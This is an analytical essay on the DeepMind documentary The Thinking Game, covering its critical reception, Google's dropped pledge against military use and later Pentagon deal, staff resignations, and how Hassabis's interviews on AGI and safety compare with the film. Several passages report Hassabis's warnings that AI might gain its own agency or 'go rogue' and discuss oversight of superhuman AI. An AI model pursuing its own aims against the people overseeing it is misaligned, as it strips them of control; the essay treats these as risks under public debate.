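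Other critics judged the film by its aims. Stimpson accepted that it aimed to look back on a decade of research, not to debate abuse. That is a fair defense of the material on chess, games and proteins, which fills most of the running time, but not of the opening with the safety summit or the closing speech about the next generation, which concern everyone's future. Taylor (2025), in *The Thinking Game (2024)*, recommended the film to anyone curious about "this scary thing called AGI", so she at least did not think it had settled the matter. Victoria Luxford of City AM, in an extract on Rotten Tomatoes, wrote that the film would not allay fears about wrongdoing but did portray the intentions behind the technology. She is right about the intentions, which the film conveys better than anything else.

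Two of these reviewers, one friendly and one hostile, confused AlphaFold with other kinds of AI. Stimpson wrote that Hassabis hoped AGI would in time predict protein structures, and treated AlphaFold as part of the effort to build a machine that could think for itself. Next Best Picture's reviewer took Hassabis's remark about the pandemic and AI-assisted science to mean that a chatbot would have greatly helped with vaccines. Neither had learned from the film that AlphaFold, the program at its center, can only predict the shapes of molecules.

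## What became of the promise on military use that the film shows?

Google no longer keeps the promise. At 35:53 in *The Thinking Game*, partway through the StarCraft match, an interviewer reminds Hassabis that when Google bought DeepMind, he got it to promise to keep the lab's technology from the military, and he agrees. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge against building weapons and some kinds of surveillance tools, and Hassabis helped announce the change. In April 2026, it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose.

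In the scene, Hassabis confirms the promise in a word or two but never describes it. The interviewer's phrase, "won't be used by the military for surveillance", could mean all military use or only military surveillance. Nobody mentions who could enforce the promise, or whether it still applied when Kohs finished the film. The interviewer's identity is unknown, and the conversation could date from any time between the sale in January 2014 and the premiere in June 2024. Kohs placed it within footage of a January 2019 match, so many viewers will assume it dates from that year. This may not mislead them much, since Hassabis told Hannah Fry in 2019 that DeepMind had ruled out military and surveillance work.

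### What Google and DeepMind promised

The 2014 promise was the broadest. Hassabis has described it as a term of the sale that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a critic of DeepMind who was a research scientist there until June 2026, gives the quotation in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. As Hassabis words it, the term would rule out even harmless military work, such as scheduling trucks. But neither Google nor DeepMind has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it had exceptions or an end date.

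The founders also got Google to agree to an ethics board. Google never published a list of its members, and there is no known case of the board ruling on a military contract. Hassabis later tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused, according to Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The essay also quotes *The Infinity Machine*, a biography in which Hassabis doubts that such a board would make the right decision in a crisis. He had decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be included when a safety question came up. He told Fry something similar about needing a seat at the table, but here he meant discussions inside Google.

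Google made a public promise of its own in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the company did not renew the contract and wrote a set of AI principles in response. Its main commitments, which Data Center Dynamics quotes, were not to pursue weapons, anything else made mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance that violated international norms. These principles covered all of Google, whereas the 2014 term covered only DeepMind's technology. But they banned much less, and Google could still sell armed forces email, logistics software or protection against hackers.

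In the same year DeepMind, Hassabis and Shane Legg signed an open pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it too. DeepMind is not known to have withdrawn its signature.

### How the promises line up with the film's release

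| Date | Promises, contracts and protests | *The Thinking Game* |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and accepts the ban on military and intelligence use | |
| 2018 | Google publishes its AI principles; DeepMind signs the pledge on autonomous weapons | Filming begins |
| May 2024 | Nearly 200 DeepMind employees sign a letter against military contracts | |
| 7 June 2024 | | Premiere in New York |
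| 4 February 2025 | Google removes its commitments on weapons and surveillance | |
| 7 February 2025 | | On sale online |
| 25 November 2025 | | Free on YouTube |
| 9 December 2025 | The Pentagon launches an AI platform for its staff, starting with Google's Gemini | |
| Mid-January 2026 | | Nearly 300 million views |
| 27 April 2026 | Press reports say Google has signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon | |
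| June to October 2026 | Several employees resign over military work | |

When the film premiered, Google's public principles still stood, but some DeepMind staff no longer believed that Google was keeping its older promise. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, three weeks before the premiere, they objected to Google's contracts with military organizations, which they thought went against its AI principles. TIME reported the letter that August. Kohs may not have known about it, and he could hardly have recut the film in three weeks.

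The film went on sale online three days after Google removed the pledge. Only people at festivals, campus showings and other early screenings could have seen the scene while the pledge was in force. One British reviewer did sense a problem. In City AM's *This future of AI is examined in this exciting new movie*, the reviewer found Hassabis sincere but "somewhat too trusting of his benefactors" about whether they would keep their promises, and thought Google's future role remained to be seen. If the review appeared with the film's British release in March 2025, as seems likely, Google had dropped the pledge more than a month earlier. (The review also identifies the speaker who brings up gunpowder as the writer Kenneth Cukier.)

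DeepMind put the film on its own YouTube channel almost ten months after the removal, and there is no sign that it added a note about it. Wordspike's machine-generated summary of the YouTube version, dated 1 December 2025, still includes the promise but no update. The summary is based on the dialogue, so it could have missed a caption or a line in the video's description. Google did not mention the change when it announced the free release either, and called the documentary "the new film".

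The summary also shows how easily the scene can mislead. It lists the promise among the film's ideas in the present tense, as a pact that prevents military misuse of AI, and recommends "DeepMind's Google pact" as a model for other organizations. A careful human viewer might have wondered whether the pact still existed, but nothing in the scene prompts that question.

It was reasonable for Kohs to include the scene in a film he finished by June 2024, and nobody expects a director to keep updating a documentary. Google is harder to excuse because it owned the film, chose the date of its free release and knew that the pledge was gone. It could easily have added a sentence about this to the film's description. The omission matters because the promise is the only concrete safeguard anyone in the film offers in response to the warnings about armies and surveillance. Without it, the audience has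 only Hassabis's view that technology is neutral and his dislike of autonomous weapons.

### How Hassabis explained the change

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, defended the new principles in a post on 4 February 2025. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights. They also wrote that companies and governments with those values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence* that the company had rolled back one of its most important ethical stances.

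Ten days later Hassabis gave a fuller explanation in an interview at a summit in Paris, published as Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said capable models had become widely available, including Chinese and open-source ones, making much of the technology a commodity. He also said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was especially capable. His examples were defenses against cyberattacks and biological attacks carried out with AI. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but said it was "just a reality" that some countries were building them.

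The point about availability is partly persuasive. When only a few companies had good models, one company's refusal could keep the technology from an army. By 2025 any army could download a decent model for free. That made the pledge less effective, but it doesn't show that the pledge did any harm, and a company may have good reasons to stay out of weapons work even when others will do it. The best models had also not become a commodity. A year later the Pentagon went to great lengths to get them on its own terms, which it would not have needed to do if free ones were just as good.

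Hassabis's geopolitical argument depends on how serious a viewer thinks the threat is. Anyone who expects democracies to have to defend themselves can reasonably want their armed forces to have good AI, and it would be unfair to treat that view as a cover for making money. But his examples, defending computer networks and detecting a dangerous virus, don't support the change well. The 2018 principles didn't prevent either, so Google could have done this work without removing its commitment on weapons designed to injure people.

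Hassabis gives a better defense of the removal in the biography, where he says it isn't realistic to draw bright lines years in advance because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". Missile defense may be an example, since few people would want to ban a weapon that shoots down incoming rockets. But a company can move a line that turns out to be in the wrong place. Turner drafted a 25-page proposal for Google that would have required human control over AI used to attack people but exempted systems that destroy incoming munitions. Google replaced its line with a general promise to weigh benefits against harms.

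In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), published on 27 April, Billy Perrigo of TIME pressed Hassabis about the promise in the film. Perrigo reminded him of the 2014 contract, noted that Google now sold DeepMind's AI to militaries including those of the United States and Israel, and asked whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so", Hassabis replied. He repeated his points about a more dangerous world and widely available models, and called work on cyber defense and biosecurity a moral duty. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

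Turner argues that Hassabis can't be right that nothing had changed, since Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the prohibitions. Hassabis is partly right, because the 2018 principles already included a test of benefits against risks for technologies that might cause overall harm. But that test did not apply to weapons and surveillance, which were listed separately among the things Google would not pursue. Google kept the test and deleted those entries, so the principles did change.

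Hassabis also left Perrigo's question about the founders' 2014 contract with Google largely unanswered, and spoke mostly about the principles that Google wrote four years later. He did not say when the contract's ban on military use ended, who agreed to end it, or whether he had objected. The 2023 merger with Google Brain probably made the ban very hard to keep. Before then, Google could have separated DeepMind's research from the products it sold to governments. Afterwards DeepMind built Gemini, and the ban would have prevented Google from selling Gemini to any army. This explanation is an inference from the timing, and neither Hassabis nor Google is known to have confirmed it.

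Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, said he was very disappointed by the removal. In an interview published a day before Perrigo's, which Turner quotes, he speculated that Google acted because it feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it would not make weapons, but he said he had no inside information.

Later in 2025, Hassabis called for an international agreement on how people should use AI but said it was "looking difficult" given the state of geopolitics, Egypt Independent reported. His views on autonomous weapons and on what governments should do have therefore stayed much the same since the film, although the company he worked for gave up its own limits.

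### The Pentagon deal and the staff

In a memo of 9 January 2026, while the film was approaching 300 million views, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their systems. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. This gave any company reason to fear refusing, but it doesn't establish why Google had changed its principles a year earlier.

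Google employees tried to stop the company from accepting similar terms. About 250 signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to block a deal without limits on weapons and surveillance. More than 600 signed a later letter asking Pichai to reject classified AI contracts. Turner sent his proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they passed him to junior colleagues and never gave him an assessment. He only outlines private conversations and warns readers that they can't verify his version, but the contract terms he discusses come from published news reports.

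According to those reports, the deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust safety filters at the government's request. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Turner considers the limits non-binding, and he seems to be right, judging by the reported wording. That wording also leaves "appropriate" undefined, and the surveillance limit applies only within the United States. The full contract isn't public and may contain other safeguards. On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

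Google's management told staff that giving the military access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. Turner replies that under such terms a provider can normally check how customers use its models, but could hardly do so on a classified network. He is guessing about the technical arrangements, but it would be odd for the Pentagon to let Google read its classified queries.

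Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had been among those selected. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records that referred to an internal ethics review before the decision. This supports what Hassabis told Axios in 2025 about having the right committees and people to consider such cases. But a committee can reject a drone contest because it knows what the drones are for. Under a contract for any lawful purpose, Google may never learn what the military does with Gemini, in which case a committee could not review those uses.

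Turner left on 9 June 2026. Collins (2026) reported in *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* that a Google director also resigned over the Pentagon contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable". Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, after a "groundswell of pushback" from employees, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune (2026) listed the public fight over defense contracts among the lab's troubles that year. Neither account shows that the contracts caused Hassabis to step down. Dean left Google at about the same time to start a company. Turner, who had urged Dean to honor the 2018 pledge, concedes that no public information connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon deal.

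The resignations continued in the fall. On 21 October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that research engineer Sofia Liguori had left because of existing military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. The BBC spoke to several other workers who had left DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

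## Did Hassabis speak differently in interviews at the time of The Thinking Game and after it?

Hassabis told interviewers much of what he says in *The Thinking Game*, often in nearly the same words, but he went further on two subjects. In 2022 he raised the danger that AI might one day act on its own, which he never identifiably discusses in the film. In 2024 an interviewer got him close to naming a year for AGI, which nobody does on screen.

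Hassabis's interviews from before *The Thinking Game* premiered in June 2024 can be compared directly with the film. The fullest one used here is a conversation of two hours and ten minutes on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Dwarkesh Patel also interviewed Hassabis on his own podcast in February 2024. A critical commentary, *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, summarizes several of Hassabis's answers.

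Later interviews show what the film's YouTube audience could have heard elsewhere, though not what Kohs left out. In June 2025, the website Futurism published Wilkins's *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025), which reported a forecast by Hassabis. A year later, the news outlet Semafor interviewed him on stage at Cannes, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published an account of the conversation, *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026). In late August 2026, three weeks after he became chair, ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presented a 15-minute video about his worries.

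| Question | *The Thinking Game* | 2022 to early 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is AGI for? | AI is "the ultimate tool" for science | To Fridman: to "solve everything else" | In Wilkins: to "colonize the galaxy" |
| When may it come? | "on the horizon now" | To Patel: no surprise if it came "in the next decade" | In Wilkins: benefits "beginning in 2030" |
| How many breakthroughs are still needed? | "about a dozen" (2019) | To Fridman: "maybe there's a few more" | At Cannes: no number, but AI must understand the physical world |
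| Is there a race? | "we're in a race to AGI" (speaker unnamed) | To Fridman: scarcity breeds competition; he wants a "positive sum world" | At Cannes: Google is holding its own in the contest for researchers |
| What could go wrong? | People may misuse a "neutral" technology | To Fridman: AI "may have its own agency"; in May 2023 he signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | In ChessBase: "bad actors", and AI going rogue |
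| Who should oversee it? | "global coordination" (speaker unnamed) | To Fridman: "everybody should have a say" | In Egypt Independent: an international agreement, though one was "looking difficult" |

### Language models that were "not ready"

Hassabis told Fridman that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were "not ready" for release on a large scale. He said researchers did not understand them well enough and lacked the tools to analyze them and limit what they did, but he was confident that the tools would come in time. He also thought that ethical questions remained open, such as whether an AI system should always announce that it is one, though he said it probably should.

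Google released its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023 and Gemini that December. By then Hassabis ran the laboratory that built Gemini. He had called his 2022 view his current position, which left him room to change it, and researchers may have learned a lot in those seventeen months. But nobody in the film asks him what had changed, which would be a natural question for someone who had heard the interview. The closest line, at 1:04:32, is that people must be careful with how they use the technology and "thoughtful about how we deploy it". That is a weaker condition than the one he gave in 2022, because a company can deploy something thoughtfully before it understands it.

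There is no sign that anyone at Google asked for this remark to be left out of the film, though Google would have had more reason to exclude it than any other remark in these interviews. Hassabis may never have said it to Kohs, and chatbots play only a small part in the story Kohs chose to tell.

Hassabis then described two kinds of danger. Bad, naive or crazy people could misuse AI, as they had misused social media. AI might also come to have its own agency, acting on its own aims, and so "could be good or bad in of itself". He wanted researchers to form hypotheses and run controlled tests, and he ruled out "live A/B testing out in the world", in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and keeps whichever does better. He objected that a powerful AI could do a lot of harm before anyone could fix it, whereas a fault in a game or a photo app is easy to fix.

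The film has similar advice, but Kohs placed it around the end of the StarCraft match, just after the exchange on Oppenheimer, so it comes across as a general remark about scientific conscience. When he spoke to Fridman, Hassabis was criticizing a specific practice that Google and most other internet companies use every day.

Kohs's arrangement is also a little unfair to Hassabis, since the film leaves its question about keeping power over AI unanswered, and a viewer could conclude that he had never thought about it. But he raised the danger himself in 2022, although he proposed a research method then rather than a way to keep control.

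### A tool or an agent

Hassabis had much more time to explain his terms in his hour-long conversation with Patel and his two-hour conversation with Fridman than he has in the film. The film's brevity most obscures what he means by "tool". He told Fridman that, given the choice, developers should begin with AI systems that are not conscious and "are just tools", until people understand them better. He was describing tools as a cautious starting point, and he did not rule out going further later.

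In the film's dialogue, by contrast, the word expresses how much AI will be able to do. A speaker says at 1:03:50 that AGI will give people a tool that can "completely reinvent our entire civilization". Kohs cuts between this speech and a conversation with Alpha about Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. Alpha first places the painting in New York, then corrects itself. It says God is reaching out to give Adam life, and that the painting "means a lot to me". When the questioner asks what it means, Alpha answers that everyone is connected and part of something bigger. The questioner calls this "pretty nice", and nobody says whether the program means anything by it.

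Hassabis had discussed that question with Fridman shortly after a Google engineer concluded that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Hassabis said that no existing system had "one iota" of consciousness and that the engineer was projecting, since people readily see purpose even in lifeless things. In the 1960s a simple program called Eliza had fooled some people just by turning their own words into questions.

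He also argued that the question will get harder. People believe that other people are conscious because they behave alike and have the same kind of brain. A machine may eventually behave like a person, but it can't have the same kind of brain, so people will have only its behavior to go on. This doesn't prove that machines can't be conscious, and Hassabis didn't say that it did. The argument would have given the audience a way to think about Alpha's remark, which the film leaves as a charming moment.

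Keeping AI unconscious, as Hassabis preferred, would do little to reduce the danger that it might act on its own, because an agent can pursue a goal without being conscious of anything, as AlphaGo did. Earlier in the interview, Hassabis had described Gato, a DeepMind model that predicts actions as well as words, as the lab's "most general agent" so far, and said that the lab was making it much larger. Fridman did not explore this weakness in Hassabis's preference for tools. He had instead asked why AI systems should always be tools and not friends.

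### What the film left out about AlphaFold

When Hassabis decides on screen to publish the structure of every known protein, nobody asks whether the predictions could help someone do harm. Hassabis told Fridman that DeepMind had consulted 30 bioethicists and other experts to make sure AlphaFold was safe before releasing it. He named synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, as a field where the same knowledge can be used for good or bad ends. This is his own account, and he didn't say what the experts had advised. But it answers an obvious objection to the scene in DeepMind's favor, and an editor who mainly wanted to make the lab look responsible would have included it. Kohs more likely left it out because it would have slowed down the happiest part of his story.

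The Thinking Game's phrase "gifts to humanity" fairly describes the 200 million protein structures, but the film leaves out the fact that the same research also became the basis for a business. Hassabis told Fridman that "not everything will be open source". He said DeepMind would develop some of the work that followed AlphaFold commercially, because he thought this would bring the most resources and have the most impact. Alphabet had already set up Isomorphic Labs, with Hassabis in charge.

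### What he wants to know

In his interview with Fridman, Hassabis still put intelligence first in DeepMind's mission and its uses second. He said that this was the mission in 2010 "and still is today". The interview took place in the middle of the filming period, so the film's different order probably reflects a choice of emphasis rather than a change of plan.

His next goal in biology was a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough for researchers to run most of their experiments on it. Finding a candidate drug takes about ten years, and he thought a virtual cell might make this ten times faster. DeepMind would work up from single proteins to their interactions, then to chains of reactions, and perhaps to a whole cell within ten years.

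None of these steps obviously requires AGI, and a series of programs like AlphaFold might deliver many of the cures Hassabis hopes for. Nobody in the film asks why DeepMind should build AGI at all, when it is the riskier project.

Hassabis told Fridman, as part of his answer, that he wants to understand the universe and could see no higher purpose. If he could put one question to an AGI, he would ask "what is the true nature of reality?" He hoped for a deeper and perhaps simpler account of physics that also explained consciousness, life and gravity. He had told Hannah Fry something similar in 2019. The film touches on this when he remembers going to Cambridge wanting to explore the edge of the universe, but it mostly justifies AGI by its usefulness. It matters how much of his motive is curiosity, because curing disease is a reason nearly everyone shares, while far fewer people would accept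 a serious risk to learn what reality is made of.

### A date, and the limits of a long interview

Patel came closest to getting Hassabis to say when AGI would arrive. He told Hassabis that Shane Legg's median estimate was 2028. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis tried to avoid committing to a date, but implied that something like AGI was on track for 2030. He also agreed that AGI might speed up further AI development.

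The film ends with AGI "on the horizon now", which could mean 2030 or 2050. Hassabis was no more precise in 2019, when he hoped to see AGI in his lifetime. He was in his early forties, so he could have meant any time up to the 2060s or later. Without a date, viewers can't judge whether a safety summit and a call for more global coordination were a reasonable response. Still, a documentary maker has good reason to avoid dates, because they can make a film look foolish within a few years.

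Patel also gave a much larger share of his interview to control and oversight. The chapters on governing superhuman AI and on safety, open source and the theft of models take up eleven and a half minutes of about an hour, or nearly a fifth. Fridman's main passage on danger and power lasts about eight and a half minutes out of 130, or between 6 and 7 percent, which is almost the same share as in the film. Fridman was independent of DeepMind, but he also asked about many other subjects, including aliens, nuclear fusion and the meaning of life.

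More time did not produce a full answer. The *Notes* call Hassabis's suggestions for keeping superhuman AI aligned (acting as people intend) "not bad ideas" and helpful in small ways. He suggested, for example, that such systems might not be so alien after all, so researchers could keep track of the knowledge being built up. But the *Notes* also compare the whole set to a "grab bag" and find it disappointing after more than fourteen years of thought. That judgment is fair, though no other laboratory had a complete solution in 2024 either.

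Hassabis again addressed oversight better on DeepMind's own podcast than one might expect. In a 2024 episode summarized in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he said some ways of building AGI were safe and others were not. He wanted countries to cooperate on designs that researchers could prove to be safe. Different people and countries would then have their own AI systems built on those designs, instead of sharing one. The film contains no proposal this definite. According to the summary, he also promised abundance and cures but gave no details of what the long-term future would look like.

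### Friendly questions

Fridman asked Hassabis one hard question that nobody asks him in the film. He said that a superintelligent AI would be one of the most powerful things in the world, that Hassabis was probably the person most likely to control it, and that power corrupts. He then asked whether Hassabis thought about that.

Hassabis said he thought about it all the time. His defenses were to stay humble, keep his old Cambridge friends, keep learning subjects that were new to him, and surround himself with ethical colleagues. These may be good habits, but they all depend on his own character and on people he has chosen. None would let an outsider stop him, or help if someone else took over his job, as Koray Kavukcuoglu did in August 2026.

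He then said that no single person or organization would run AI, and that it should "belong to humanity". Alphabet wholly owned DeepMind at the time. Fridman did not ask how humanity would come to own something that a public company was paying for, and instead asked whether Hassabis had any advice for young people.

Fridman had introduced the question about power by calling Hassabis one of the kindest and most loved people in AI, and he opened and closed the interview by saying what an honor it was. He seems to like his guest, much as Kohs likes the people he films. Podcasters also depend on access, since a host who embarrasses one famous guest may find it harder to book the next. DeepMind didn't take part in the edit, which removes one source of pressure on the host but doesn't ensure that he asks a follow-up question.

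Sometimes the interviewer is not independent. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences published a conversation in which James Manyika questioned Hassabis about AI and science. Manyika is the Google executive who, with Hassabis, defended the end of the company's pledge on weapons. Such a conversation can still be informative, but readers might mistake it for an independent scholarly discussion, and the academy's name doesn't make it less controlled.

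### The lines he repeats

Many of the most personal lines in the film also turn up elsewhere. In the table, a speaker is Hassabis unless it says otherwise.

| In the film | Elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A computer is a "magical device" that extends the mind | "a very magical device" (to Fridman) |
| As a child he was always "thinking about thinking" | Chess leads to "thinking about thinking" (to Fridman) |
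| Investors gave him "some of the looks" one can imagine | "the kind of looks we got" (to Fridman) |
| "AI" was "almost an embarrassing word" in universities | Working on it was "career suicide" (to Fridman, and again at Cannes) |
| "It is going to matter who builds AI" (speaker unnamed) | "it matters who builds" (to Fridman) |
| AlphaFold's structures are "gifts to humanity" (speaker unnamed) | AlphaFold is "a kind of a gift" to science (to Fridman) |

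This is good evidence that the film reports his usual account of himself, not one that Kohs coaxed out of him or assembled in the edit. It also suggests that some of the film's intimacy comes from its settings. A remark can sound private when made to a single cameraman late at night, even if the speaker has also made it on a podcast.

Repetition doesn't show that an account is complete, however. In the film, Hassabis turns away from chess after playing a long game in Liechtenstein and thinking about curing cancer. He told Fridman that he stopped partly because he got into computers and partly because he realized there were "many other great games out there to play too". Both explanations can be true, but Kohs used the one that leads to AlphaFold, which suited his story.

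The line about who builds AI also changes meaning with its context. In the film it comes directly after the Sputnik comparison and the talk of a race with China, so "who" seems to mean which country. When Hassabis said it to Fridman, he explained that an AI system would learn most things for itself but would keep a "residue" of its makers' culture and values. He then turned to geopolitics, but mainly to regret how badly countries cooperated, for example on climate change. If the speaker in the film is Hassabis, the edit makes him sound more interested in winning than he did in the interview.

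### After the film

By the time the film reached YouTube in November 2025, Hassabis was giving dates in public, while the film's viewers heard only that AGI was on the horizon. In June 2025, Wilkins reported that Hassabis expected AGI to let people colonize the galaxy "beginning in 2030", and called the claim extraordinary. Hassabis can't have meant that anyone would reach another star by then, and was presumably describing the start of an era. He had already told Fridman in 2022 that AI would help humanity "travel the stars", but now he attached a year to that hope, less than five years away.

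He still expressed worries alongside his optimism. On *Radio Davos*, the World Economic Forum's podcast, he said that people would be in "uncharted territory" once AGI arrived. In the video that ChessBase presented in August 2026, he said there were "two things to worry about". One was that bad actors, from individuals "all the way up to nation states", would use technology meant for curing diseases to do harm. The other, according to ChessBase's description, was AI going rogue. He had given Fridman the same two dangers, in the same order, four years earlier. The video may date from before he became chair and may not be independent of Google, because it is unclear when he recorded it or who made it.

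Hassabis faced more pressure in an interview at Cannes in June 2026. Google's shares had just fallen by almost 7 percent in a day after Jumper and Shazeer left, and Reed Albergotti of Semafor asked him about it in front of an audience. According to 凤凰网, Hassabis answered that Google was winning its share of the contest for talent and still had the broadest group of researchers in the industry. The Thinking Game, which shows Jumper leading the AlphaFold team, was still on DeepMind's channel.

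Hassabis also said at Cannes that he doubted AI could reach AGI by improving itself through text and code alone. He said it would have to understand the physical world, which was why DeepMind was putting so much work into models that handle video. In the film, a speaker says that a system trained on everything people have put on the internet would know much of what humans can do, and concludes that "it might just work". The two views are compatible if that training data includes online video, of which Google owns the largest collection.

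His view at Cannes therefore suited his employer, but it also predated the business. He connected it to his 2007 research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, which had led him to think of imagination as a kind of simulator. He had earlier tried to simulate a whole society in *Republic*, a 2003 computer game that by his account failed because it was too far ahead of its time. The film presents his other early games fondly but never mentions *Republic*.

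## What do the films leave out that other records contain?

The most serious omission from the two films is the dispute over who would control DeepMind. Its founders tried for years to gain more independence from Google and failed in 2021, while Kohs was filming at the lab. *The Thinking Game* covers the sale to Google but not this dispute. Other omissions are easier to excuse, and one even deprived DeepMind of some credit.

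Two books cover much of what the films leave out. Hassabis cooperated with Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of him, but not with Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), a history of the AI race.

The table lists five matters related to the AGI mission or to safety. It covers all the dialogue in Coconote's transcript of *AlphaGo* and the dialogue in *The Thinking Game* up to 58:45, which includes DeepMind's founding and sale and AlphaFold's first contest.

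| Matter | What happened | In the films |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010; on leave by August 2019 | Nobody names him |
| Royal Free patient data | Agreement with the hospital in September 2015; regulator's ruling in July 2017 | Nobody mentions it |
| Independence from Google | Talks ended in April 2021 | DeepMind could "run independently in London" |
| Technical safety research | DeepMind published papers on it from 2016 | *AlphaGo*: "there are already people thinking about those dangers" |
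| Products | Merger with Google Brain in April 2023; Gemini in December 2023 | DeepMind did "not deal with products" |

### The third founder

*The Thinking Game* presents only two of DeepMind's three founders. Hassabis recalls persuading Shane Legg that a company was the right way to build AGI, and a speaker who must be Legg says that "Demis and myself" planned to fill it with brilliant scientists. The film doesn't identify the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, though he may appear in the background of a shot.

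The story Kohs tells explains Suleyman's absence better than the film's length does. Hassabis and Legg were scientists who shared an obsession with AGI, while Suleyman, the third founder, looked after applications and business, according to Huxiu. Kohs had time to name him, which would take about three seconds, because the film spends almost five minutes on Hassabis's teenage job at a games company, including *Theme Park*.

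There were also personal and commercial reasons to leave Suleyman out. Huxiu's essayist writes that he had to leave in 2019 after staff complained about his harsh management, and that Hassabis then tried to erase him from the lab's history. The essay gives no evidence for the second claim and introduces its findings as mostly gossip. But Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) also refers to an "estranged cofounder", surely Suleyman. In March 2024, three months before the premiere, Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business, a direct competitor. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the film keeps Elon Musk, who had helped found two rival labs by then.

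Suleyman's absence also affects what the audience learns about safety. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, on the forum LessWrong, describes him as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. The film credits only Hassabis with winning a promise from Google.

Suleyman also led DeepMind's first work in medicine. In September 2015, six months before the match in Seoul, the lab agreed with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to develop Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to patients with kidney injuries. The trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million people. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law by sharing them. Mind Matters' *Confirmed* (2019) calls the sharing illegal but doesn't mention that the ruling was against the trust, not DeepMind. It adds that Google decided in 2018 to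 absorb the health project into its main operations.

*AlphaGo* could not have covered the ruling because it premiered three months earlier. *The Thinking Game* could have, though a dispute about kidney patients' records has little to do with games or proteins, and a fair account would have taken several minutes. DeepMind also gained from the omission. The case has no direct bearing on AGI, but the film depends a good deal on its audience trusting good intentions. This was a rare occasion when an outside regulator examined a DeepMind project and found a serious fault, even though the people running it meant well and the app was useful.

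### The talks with Google

*The Thinking Game* does raise the question of independence. Someone who used to have lunch with Hassabis remembers wondering whether any commercial company would give the research time or keep "breathing down their necks" for a return. Less than a minute later, viewers hear the answer that DeepMind could join Google and still run independently.

That answer did not satisfy the founders for long. Olson, then at The Wall Street Journal, reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for a separate legal structure of a kind nonprofit groups use. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. In April, Hassabis had told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He also said that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of the lab's work.

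That call came between two of the triumphs in the last part of the film: AlphaFold's contest result in late 2020 and the free release of its structures, which began in July 2021. Kohs probably had no footage of the negotiations, since his access was to the lab. But after Olson's report, he could have asked Hassabis about them on camera without revealing a secret. He may have asked and cut the answer, or he may have found the subject dull beside proteins. Corporate law is also hard to film, and Google, which paid for the film, had good reason to avoid the subject.

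Kohs could have covered this in a couple of minutes. The omission does more harm than the others because it changes the meaning of a line he kept. "Run independently" fairly described the deal in 2014, but by the time the film came out, the founders had asked for real independence and been refused. Viewers learn that Google solved DeepMind's shortage of computing power, but not that the people who sold the company came to see Google's ownership as a danger.

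In the film, Hassabis recalls being "pretty adamant" that DeepMind should be in London when Peter Thiel wanted it in Silicon Valley. In August 2026, three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). They also thought the lab was losing some of its independence as it lost its separate chief executive. One of them called this a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

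### ChatGPT and the turn to products

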